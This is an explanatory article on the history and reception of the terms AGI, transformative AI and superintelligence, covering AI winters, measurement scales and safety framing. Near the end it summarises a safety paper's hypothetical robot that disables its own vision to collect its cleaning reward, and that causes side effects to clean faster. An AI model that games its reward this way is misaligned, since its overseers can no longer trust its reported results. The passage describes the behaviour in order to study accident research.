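# How Researchers and Funders Respond to the Terms AGI and Transformative AI

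## The terms and the two audiences

Artificial general intelligence, high-level machine intelligence, transformative AI and superintelligence are names for artificial intelligence (AI) that would match people, outdo them, or change how they live on a very large scale. Researchers, companies, foundations and governments use these terms when they make forecasts, ask for money, draft laws and warn of danger. The terms differ in meaning and in how people react to them. A scientist or an investor who will discuss one at length may stop listening when they hear another.

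This kind of trouble predates all four terms. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the term "artificial intelligence" in a funding proposal in 1955. Half a century later, some people in the field he had named preferred not to use it.

### What each term measures

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, contrasts AGI with programs that are skilled at one narrow task, such as playing a board game or driving a car. Definitions differ, so two people can disagree about whether AGI exists even if they agree about what every existing system can do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses a standard based on jobs. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google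 DeepMind proposed a scale that runs from no AI, through "emerging" and "competent", up to "superhuman". They already counted a handful of chatbots as emerging AGI, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

In surveys of AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The surveys also use the term full automation of labour (FAOL) for the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Earlier definitions of HLMI were less demanding. Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of these terms, gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version as AI that could do the work of most occupations at least as well as an ordinary person. Because the surveys' definition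 includes cost, a machine that could do any office job, but only for more than the salary, would not be HLMI, though it would be AGI by most definitions.

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that brings about a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, framed the definition around AI's effect on society, so that a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. For example, a program limited to chemistry would be transformative if it changed medicine and industry on that scale. The definition also excludes a program as versatile as a person if nobody uses it.

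Superintelligence, in the research literature, is AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. The term describes a level of ability, and the usual definition is again Bostrom's. It sets a much higher bar than the other three terms, although according to AISafety.info, AI might clear it soon after the others if AI systems began to improve themselves. Since September 2026, the US executive branch has also preferred the word as a name for AI in general.

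### Who is listening, and what they stake

The technical audience consists of machine-learning researchers and engineers in universities and companies. (Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data rather than from rules written by a programmer.) These people stake their professional standing on their claims, because their colleagues referee their papers, sit on hiring committees and remember what they have claimed. In a 1984 panel discussion, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, gave a rare public account of falling short of his own claims. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him that he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them."

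The funding audience includes private and public investors, foundations and government agencies. They risk money, often other people's, and must later explain to a board, a minister or shareholders where it went. Many of them cannot judge technical claims themselves, so they rely on scientists' judgement. In the early 1970s the head of Britain's Science Research Council, which had to decide on requests for AI grants, asked Sir James Lighthill for a survey of the field. Lighthill was a famous hydrodynamicist, as McCarthy noted in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*.

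A researcher could also lose a grant over promises that somebody else had made. Schank expected the trouble of the 1980s to begin in large companies, which were staffing their AI groups with people who had done little more than read a book on the subject. He predicted that when those groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, well above the agencies that paid for research.

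### Three ways a word can act on a listener

Listeners sometimes misunderstand a term. An engineer may take "transformative AI" to mean AI built on the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, and AISafety.info's definition includes a note that the two are unrelated. Listeners can also feel certain of a meaning the speaker never intended. Schank told the 1984 panel about a property developer with a doctorate in biology who wanted to build an industrial park for companies making "expert systems", programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. The developer thought these programs held everything a person knows and behaved just like that person. When Schank told him that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were.

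A listener may also understand a word but dislike the people or failures it brings to mind. McCarthy said that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with "cybernetics", the study of control and communication in animals and machines, as the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's recalled on AI's fiftieth anniversary. He did not want to have to accept Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, as a guru or argue with him. Sun writes that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, avoids the term AGI as too "religious" and "sci-fi".

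People understand and like some other words, but later hold them against the speaker. In 1971 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began a five-year programme in "speech understanding". Its managers believed researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had promised a system that would respond to a pilot's spoken commands. The researchers built one that recognised spoken English only if the speaker put the words in a particular order. In 1974 DARPA cancelled a contract worth three million dollars a year. The roboticist Hans Moravec later said that researchers who had promised DARPA too much in one proposal felt unable to promise less in the next, so they promised more.

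A one-sentence definition will clear up a misunderstanding, and a new name may remove an old association, at least for a time. Neither does much to change expectations, because funders will also expect something of the work under its new name.

### A name in a grant proposal

McCarthy was an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire when he sought funding for a summer workshop. In June 1955 he and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, met Robert Morison of the Rockefeller Foundation, who was unsure whether the foundation would fund such a visionary project. At the end of August, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for "a 2 month, 10 man study of artificial intelligence" in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They started from the conjecture that people can, in principle, describe every feature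 of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves.

They thought a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a single summer. They conceded that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was their own inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Seventy Years After the Birth of AI, the Work Begins* puts the resulting grant at $7,500.

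McCarthy gave more than one account of why he chose the name "artificial intelligence". "I had to call it something," he told an interviewer for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). In the same interview he recalled that he and Shannon had earlier collected a volume of papers under the title *Automata Studies*. He had hoped for papers on artificial intelligence, and one or two authors wrote about it, but a number of the others wrote just about automata. The course notes *Lecture 9* quote him as saying, in a debate that the BBC broadcast in 1973, that he invented the term because "we were trying to get money for a summer study in 1956". These accounts are compatible, since he needed a title for a funding request and had already seen a more sober title bring in papers on the wrong subject.

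The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that others at the workshop would have preferred "complex information processing". In *Conjoined Twins* (2023), a column for Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes "artificial intelligence" as a brand from the start, which researchers at a few elite institutions used to tie their work to lofty goals, win research support and strengthen their position within the new discipline of computer science. The document that named the field also predicted a significant advance that summer, which did not happen. McCarthy called the idea "very much over optimistic" in 2007.

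### The AI winters and the flight from the name

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and interest in it decline after high expectations. Popular histories usually list two, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another from about 1987 to 2000.

Lighthill's 1973 survey helped to bring on the earlier AI winter in Britain. He found that AI had failed to reach its grandiose objectives, and the academic establishment, including the funding council, lost confidence in the field for almost a decade. When British researchers next attempted a major programme, in September 1982, they called it "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", according to a later introduction to the *Lighthill 1973 Report*. In the United States, DARPA was also cutting back, partly because of broken promises and partly because the law had required it since 1969 to fund research with a direct military mission, which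 much of AI did not have.

Haigh disputes that the 1970s were an AI winter. He cites membership of the main American special-interest group for AI, which grew from 1,241 when Lighthill's survey appeared to 3,500 by mid-1978. Some of the largest funders did back away from AI in those years, but that was also when computer scientists were joining the field fastest, so the two audiences can move in opposite directions.

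The later collapse is not disputed. Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024) that companies rushed to buy expert systems in the early 1980s, a label that promoters often offered as a less controversial alternative to "artificial intelligence". DARPA returned to the field with a large programme that was to include self-driving military vehicles. Drew McDermott of Yale, who introduced the 1984 panel, told colleagues what might follow if all this disappointed. Companies would lose interest, money would dry up for anything connected with AI, and then, he said, "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." Some people were already calling this prospect the "AI Winter", though McDermott thought it unlikely.

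It came within about five years. The market for the specialised computers that ran AI programs collapsed in 1987, and DARPA stopped trying to build the vehicle at the end of that year. Companies that had bought software to replace experts found they had to hire new experts to maintain it; by 1989 the computer maker DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its own systems. The gentler label "expert systems" did not protect the field. It was as common in print as "artificial intelligence" at its peak in the late 1980s, but it fell out of use faster in the following decade.

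The change affected universities more slowly than companies. In *Between the Booms* (2024), Haigh reports no sign that established AI professors left for other fields in large numbers or that their courses disappeared. But grants became harder to win, which left fewer openings for graduate students and young researchers. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak and reached its low around 1999.

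Many people kept working on much the same problems under different names. Programmers who automated decisions with coded rules now sold "business logic". Researchers spoke of machine learning, knowledge-based systems, informatics or computational intelligence. In the New York Times article *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* (2005), John Markoff wrote that at the field's low point some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term artificial intelligence "for fear of being viewed as wild-eyed dreamers". On the funding side, The Economist in 2007 quoted Alex Castro as saying that investors were put off by "voice recognition" because they associated it, like "artificial intelligence", with systems that had too often failed to live up to their promises.

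Some researchers had reasons other than fear of the name "AI" for using a different label. By the 1980s, the leading AI departments had pushed neural networks (programs loosely modelled on the connections between brain cells) out of their textbooks, so people who worked on such networks had reason to feel more at home elsewhere, whatever funders thought of the term "AI". An IBM group that made great progress in speech recognition with statistical methods never regarded its work as AI. Haigh attributes the neural-network researchers' change of label to both the stigma left by the AI winter and the cold welcome from AI's own institutions, but the surviving evidence does not show how much each contributed.

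The term "artificial intelligence" regained favour as results improved. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat all its rivals in an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and investors came back. The term began to mean mainly neural networks only in the past few years. Before that, promoters of neural networks tended to say "machine learning", "deep learning" or "big data". A smaller group of researchers had taken up "AGI", which came into use in the early 2000s, when "artificial intelligence" was still out of favour.

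## The case for naming AGI openly as the goal

Some researchers called their work machine learning or informatics, names that suggested a less ambitious goal than "artificial intelligence". The people who adopted the term AGI instead wanted a name for the field's original goal, and some of them later wrote it into company mission statements.

### A title for a book

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland first used the term AGI in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes his definition, which covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any job that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud thought that AGI might arrive within the first few decades of the twenty-first century, along with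 molecular nanotechnology, the manufacture of goods by tiny machines that copy themselves.

The name did not spread from Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ways to build AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he knew this was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked it better than the alternatives. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date the coinage to 2001 and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper.

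The term "AGI", which its supporters now treat as the frank name, was itself chosen as a softer alternative. Publishing under the title "Real AI" would have implied that the rest of the field's AI was not real. Goertzel also passed over "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred, because he thought its opposite, "weak AI", was needlessly insulting to people who had built systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind.

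Legg at first kept some distance from the term AGI. In the preface to his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), he mentions "so called artificial general intelligence (AGI)" as the interest of a particular community, and he calls his own subject "universal artificial intelligence". Two years later Demis Hassabis, who was founding DeepMind with Legg and looking for investors, gave a talk at a conference on San Francisco Bay. According to an account on the website of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, he said he would discuss different approaches to building something, stalled before naming it, and then said "AGI".

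### What supporters expect from a plain name

One hope was to bring the field back to the aims of the Dartmouth proposal. Legg complained that by 2008, books and papers on AI rarely discussed what intelligence is or what the field was trying to achieve. They usually mentioned the Turing test (whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in conversation), remarked that intelligence is poorly defined, and moved on to algorithms. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) describes human-level intelligence as an open or unspoken goal for many researchers, from Dartmouth to today's leading companies. If this is right, people who say "AGI" are openly stating a goal that many of their colleagues share. That does not make the goal a good one, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that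 it misdirects research.

A name also helps people find one another. Goertzel and Gubrud worked near each other in Maryland and had both written about AGI, but they did not meet until Gubrud came to an AGI conference in 2010. Legg's area of the subject had few researchers. Its central idea was AIXI, his supervisor Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an agent that learns to act optimally in any setting where a general agent can. Legg wrote that AIXI was not widely known in universities but had captured the imagination of people interested in AGI. That shared interest matters for a goal that may take decades, because somebody has to keep working on it when other problems are easier to publish on and fund. These examples are encouraging, but they cover only people the idea already attracted and do not show how many graduate students heard the term "AGI" and chose another supervisor.

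Supporters also think that funders should know what they are paying for. Legg thanks the Swiss National Science Foundation for two grants and adds that many funding agencies "are not willing to support such blue-sky research". A researcher who names the goal loses those agencies at the start, but the remaining funders have less reason to feel cheated later. DARPA's managers felt cheated because they thought they had bought a system that would obey a pilot's voice. OpenAI's 2018 charter is a good example of naming the goal openly. It defines AGI, commits the company to trying to build it directly, and acknowledges that the timeline is uncertain. It also states, unusually for a document that investors read, that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build AGI.

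Researchers can be open about their goal, however, and still misjudge how quickly they will make progress. In 1955, McCarthy and his colleagues stated openly what they wanted to build, but they overestimated how much of it they could achieve in a summer.

Another argument for naming AGI is safety, because people can hardly discuss the dangers of a technology in advance if they have no name for it. Gubrud needed the term to warn that a military production system run entirely by advanced AI would make a confrontation between rough equals unstable, because each side would feel pressure to start building up its forces first. He expected wage labour to disappear as an organising principle of the world economy and thought the world would ultimately need an integrated international security system. Legg ended his thesis with a chapter that asks, among other things, whether building intelligent machines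 is a good idea. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls for a global conversation about how to govern AGI systems, distribute their benefits fairly and share access to them.

Announcing the goal may also bring the danger closer. Gubrud expected nations to start racing towards molecular manufacturing once it seemed achievable with, say, a five-year effort. The same reasoning applies to AGI, since a laboratory that persuades its funders that AGI is within reach will probably persuade its rivals too. Under OpenAI's charter, the company would help another organisation with safety instead of racing it in "late-stage AGI development". This clause can work only if people agree on what counts as late-stage AGI development.

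### The objection that the term is too vague

Goertzel himself finds fault with all three words in "artificial general intelligence." "Artificial" suggests tools, and he does not think AGI is only about building tools. He objects to "general" because no intelligence in the real world will ever be totally general, and to "intelligence" because nobody has a wholly clear idea of what it is. Legg and Hutter collected more than seventy definitions. Critics go further, arguing that a company that promises AGI has promised nothing in particular, because it can choose the definition after it sees what it has built.

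Definitions of AGI vary considerably. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions of AGI or closely related concepts. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed five tasks, including cooking in an arbitrary kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models of mid-2023 were already AGI because they could discuss and do such a wide range of things. Goertzel and Pennachin's book, which launched the name, defined AGI without comparing it to people, as a system with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems, including ones it did not know about when it was built.

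Legg's thesis gives an early precise definition of machine intelligence. He scores an agent by how well it performs across all environments a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Nobody can run the full test, because there are infinitely many environments, and AIXI, the agent that would score highest, needs infinite computing power. More recent proposals compare machines with people.

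### A ladder of levels

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade a system on two scales, performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. If the task is writing English, the comparison includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard, and is rated either narrow or general.

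To grade a general system, an assessor would choose a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help. The assessor would then compare the system with skilled adults on each task and award the highest level it reaches on most of them. The grade would depend only on ability, not on whether anyone has put the system to use or whether it is conscious.

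| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | None |
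| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that require factual accuracy. The models' overall rating was therefore "Emerging AGI". The paper calls a general system at level 5 artificial superintelligence. That is an easier standard than Bostrom's, because the system has to beat every human but need not be far ahead.

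The ladder clears up some disagreements about whether AGI exists, because the people disagreeing may have different levels in mind. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI fits level 1, Legg's and Suleyman's fit about level 2, and OpenAI's fits level 4.

Morris and colleagues leave much of the measuring undone, though. Their paper has no list of tasks and no rule about which are compulsory. They also leave unclear how many a system must pass. They refer to a "majority" of a future benchmark, then say that the right share will probably be very high, but decline to name a figure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to the paper's division of all systems into narrow and general. They propose a graded scale of generality, which has five levels according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria.

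The comparison with skilled adults also makes level 2, Competent AGI, harder to reach than it sounds. Hardly anyone can translate, program and advise on tax as well as the median professional in each field. A Competent AGI would have a wider range of skills than any living person.

### A score out of a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts by defining AGI in one sentence, as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. People who disagree about much else in AI signed this definition. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models.

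Hendrycks and colleagues turn their definition of AGI into a number using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists derived the theory from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests, and most major intelligence tests now follow it. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues give ten broad abilities 10% each, then split each 10% among narrow abilities. General knowledge, for instance, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture at 2% each. An assessor gives the system tasks like those psychologists give people, such as retelling the gist of a story or working out an unstated rule from feedback. The points add up to an "AGI Score", and 100% means AGI. There is no fixed set of questions, and anyone can do the assessment by hand.

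| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
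| Total | 27% | 57% |

OpenAI's models more than doubled their score in two years, with the largest gains in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it.

The total depends heavily on how the domain scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, but a simple sum lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and no long-term memory would score 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain, and compares models under a family of averages. Each average raises the ten domain scores, written as fractions between 0 and 1, to a power *p*, takes the mean of the results, and raises that mean to the power 1/*p*. With *p* = 1 this is the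 ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. With *p* = ½ it scores about 49%. As *p* approaches 0 the result becomes the geometric mean, in which a zero in any domain makes the total zero, and GPT-5 scores zero. The choice of *p* is a judgement about what general intelligence is, and further testing of GPT-5 would not settle it.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues with taking its ten domains from existing psychology, so that nobody can quietly drop inconvenient ones after seeing a model's results. But the paper also points out that they never state whether prompted performance is enough, so it is unclear whether a system that answered every question perfectly, but only when asked, would count as AGI. The proposal's score also leaves out physical skills, and its designers do not offer it as a forecast of which jobs AI will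 automate.

### Which people to compare with

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, fault earlier measures, including the AGI Score, for missing parts of human cognition and lacking solid comparisons with human performance. They propose giving people and machines the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools. The human sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least a secondary education. Each system's profile would show the percentage of that sample it outperforms in each of ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. This is still a plan, since the three profiles in the paper are for hypothetical systems, and good tests are scarce for several of the faculties.

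Legg, Meredith Ringel Morris and Allan Dafoe worked on both DeepMind papers, but the comparison group changed from adults skilled at the task to adults with a secondary education. The second standard is much lower, since a system can outperform the median school-leaver in chemistry long before it matches the median chemist.

Legg now also divides AGI into two stages. A "minimal" AGI can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. A "full" AGI can do everything human minds are capable of, including the work of the greatest scientists and composers. Minimal AGI is close to his original definition, so the questions Morris and colleagues raised about which tasks and which people that definition covers apply here too. Full AGI would be hard to confirm because, as Burnell and colleagues concede, no practical sample of people is likely to capture the full scope of human ability. A system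 could outscore every volunteer and still fall short of the best physicist alive.

None of these measures binds the companies that use the word. OpenAI's definition is based on economically valuable work, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left for others to measure. The company's emphasis has also shifted. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published five principles that emphasized AGI less than the charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). OpenAI's public policy agenda that June still described its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity (OpenAI, 2026). By 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were writing about limits on "superintelligence".

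Even so, by publishing a loosely defined goal in its charter, OpenAI gave an opponent something to hold it to. The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* reports that the exact definition of AGI has blurred since 2018, and that OpenAI's vision of AGI was at the centre of the allegations in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

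## The case for cautious, outcome-based terms

OpenAI's charter committed the company to AGI, a goal that researchers define in many ways. Others who expected as much from AI chose milder terms, and some defined advanced AI by its effects. They wanted to discuss the technology with scientists and donors who might balk at "AGI" or "superintelligence", without first settling what intelligence is.

### Defining AI by its consequences

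In May 2016, when Open Philanthropy was about to make risks from advanced AI a major priority, Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* which kind of AI the organisation had in mind. He thought it worth asking of any cause whether a development in that field could compare with the most significant developments in history. He expected the answer to be no for most causes, but he thought there was a serious possibility that AI could compare with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and he based his definition of transformative AI on that comparison.

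Because that definition leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one. Under it, AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- AI systems can do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop some other technology, and people come to credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on this scale.
- AI systems can do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its total wages, unaided and for about what it would cost to employ people.
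- A technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

Some of these conditions concern what AI can do, and others concern its effects. AI could meet the condition about jobs even if employers didn't use it, but it could meet the condition about weapons and surveillance only if the world had changed. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, but he thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

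He wanted a more inclusive term than AGI, HLMI or superintelligence for two reasons. First, an AI with only a few strengths could have different benefits and risks from a superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention. Second, he saw many ways for AI to have a transformative effect, some of which do not require a machine to reproduce most of what human brains do. This mattered for his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

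The definition also sets aside whether machines could have consciousness or emotions, so someone who thinks computers will never understand anything can still discuss whether computers will transform the economy.

In one respect, though, predicting transformative AI is a larger claim than predicting AGI, even though the term is milder. Someone who predicts AGI is describing only what a machine will be able to do, and may expect businesses to take fifty years to adopt it. Predicting transformative AI involves claiming less about the machine itself, but it means claiming that life will change as much as it did when humans took up farming or built factories.

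### A definition that most newcomers misread

Three years later, Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it unless they already knew Open Philanthropy's work. He thought the mistake understandable, because many people were talking about a "4th industrial revolution", which sounds like what Karnofsky described but usually means a much smaller change.

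Muehlhauser tried to repair the definition by charting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the first industrial revolution than they did around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions. He also clarified that developments in AI might more or less lock in a change of this size within a few decades, before most of it was visible, just as the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been almost guaranteed by 1810.

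The chart makes the scale clear, but the words "transformative AI" alone suggest something smaller, partly because so many people use "transform" loosely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, collected examples from the consulting firm Deloitte, the Brookings Institution and the White House, which wrote in 2018 that AI was "quickly transforming American life and American business". A forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years is puzzling to a reader used to such phrases, because AI already seems transformative.

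Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone preferred "transformative AI" to "AGI" but proposed dividing the term into three levels. At every level the change is practically irreversible, meaning no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. "Narrowly transformative AI" changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative AI" changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative AI" changes the basic measures of human well-being as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

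This scheme gives "transformative AI" a weaker meaning than Karnofsky's and moves his meaning to "radically transformative". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone saw the middle level as useful because many people thought the radical kind was hundreds or thousands of years away, or impossible. "Transformative AI" therefore offered "a more widely acceptable alternative" for scholars who wanted to discuss extreme effects. But the term is more acceptable partly because it describes a smaller change. Readers now have to check whether a writer means a change like electricity or one like the industrial revolution.

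### Safety research in ordinary technical language

Others tried the same approach with the technical audience. In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, hosted about 70 researchers at a conference on AI safety in San Juan, Puerto Rico. It invited no reporters. An open letter followed, and by 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

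The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which it explains as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not use the words AGI, superintelligence or extinction, and the closest it comes to a warning is a phrase about "avoiding potential pitfalls".

People with very different worries could sign the open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned about machines smarter than people, signed it alongside Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI's *AI Magazine* printed it with a note that nearly 7,000 people had signed, including many AAAI Fellows.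 The total later passed 11,000.

The signatures do not show how many of these people feared superintelligence. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, said he and his colleagues wanted to calm the alarm in the press and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software digging too far into an applicant's data. He said an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us", but a companion document to the letter had a section on superintelligence.

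The letter's mild wording did not prevent alarming coverage. Popular Science criticised CNET and BBC News for their headlines and accused journalists of inventing a panic. The article's author had to add an update after Elon Musk committed $10 million to research grants that the institute would administer and spoke of scenarios in which human civilisation does not recover. In the update, the author conceded that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. The letter that researchers had signed was about reliable software and did not name the dangers Musk gave as the reason for his donation.

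In the summer of 2016 the White House held symposia on AI research. In *Transcript*, a recorded conversation for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) recalled that speakers there often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. When they turned to their own work, many raised control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought were also long-term problems.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presents safety as the study of accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when designers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process, or make other errors in building a machine-learning system. It argues that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking superintelligent agents, and that invoking them can lead to speculation without precision. Olah (2016) announced the paper in *Bringing Precision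 to the AI Safety Discussion*, where he wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative".

The paper illustrates five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
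- **Scalable oversight:** the robot cannot ask about every object it finds, so it has to judge for itself which ones somebody still wants.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** the robot learns habits in an office that are dangerous on a factory floor.

Researchers can express each problem mathematically and work on it. To keep a robot from breaking a vase, for example, a designer might penalise it by the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s₀*) between the room's present state, *sᵢ*, and its starting state, *s₀*. But such a robot would resist every change to the room, including changes that people make. The designer could instead compare the robot's effects with what would have happened if it had stood still. That works better, but stopping suddenly may be dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Researchers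 can test ideas like these without having any opinion about superintelligence.

In 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), Amodei, by then at OpenAI, said he had been unhappy with how the AI safety community phrased things because its abstract descriptions did not seem actionable. He added that machine-learning researchers largely thought AI safety was about machines malevolently attacking their creators. "We shouldn't go around with every other word we say being AGI," he said. Nobody could experiment on AGI in 2017, so he looked for problems that exist in both a near and a distant form. For example, a speech recogniser trained on American speakers does terribly with Indian accents, and an AGI trained in a simulation might break things in the real world for a similar reason.

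This argument is about more than public relations, because the research will still have made ordinary systems more reliable if the distant problem never arrives or arrives in a different form. Researchers can therefore take part without making their careers depend on a forecast.

The drawback was that some readers missed the point. Amodei said some people saw at once how safety work could be done, while others told him it was just machine learning and they could not see how it connected to AGI. He and his colleagues would then try to write another paper explaining the connection.

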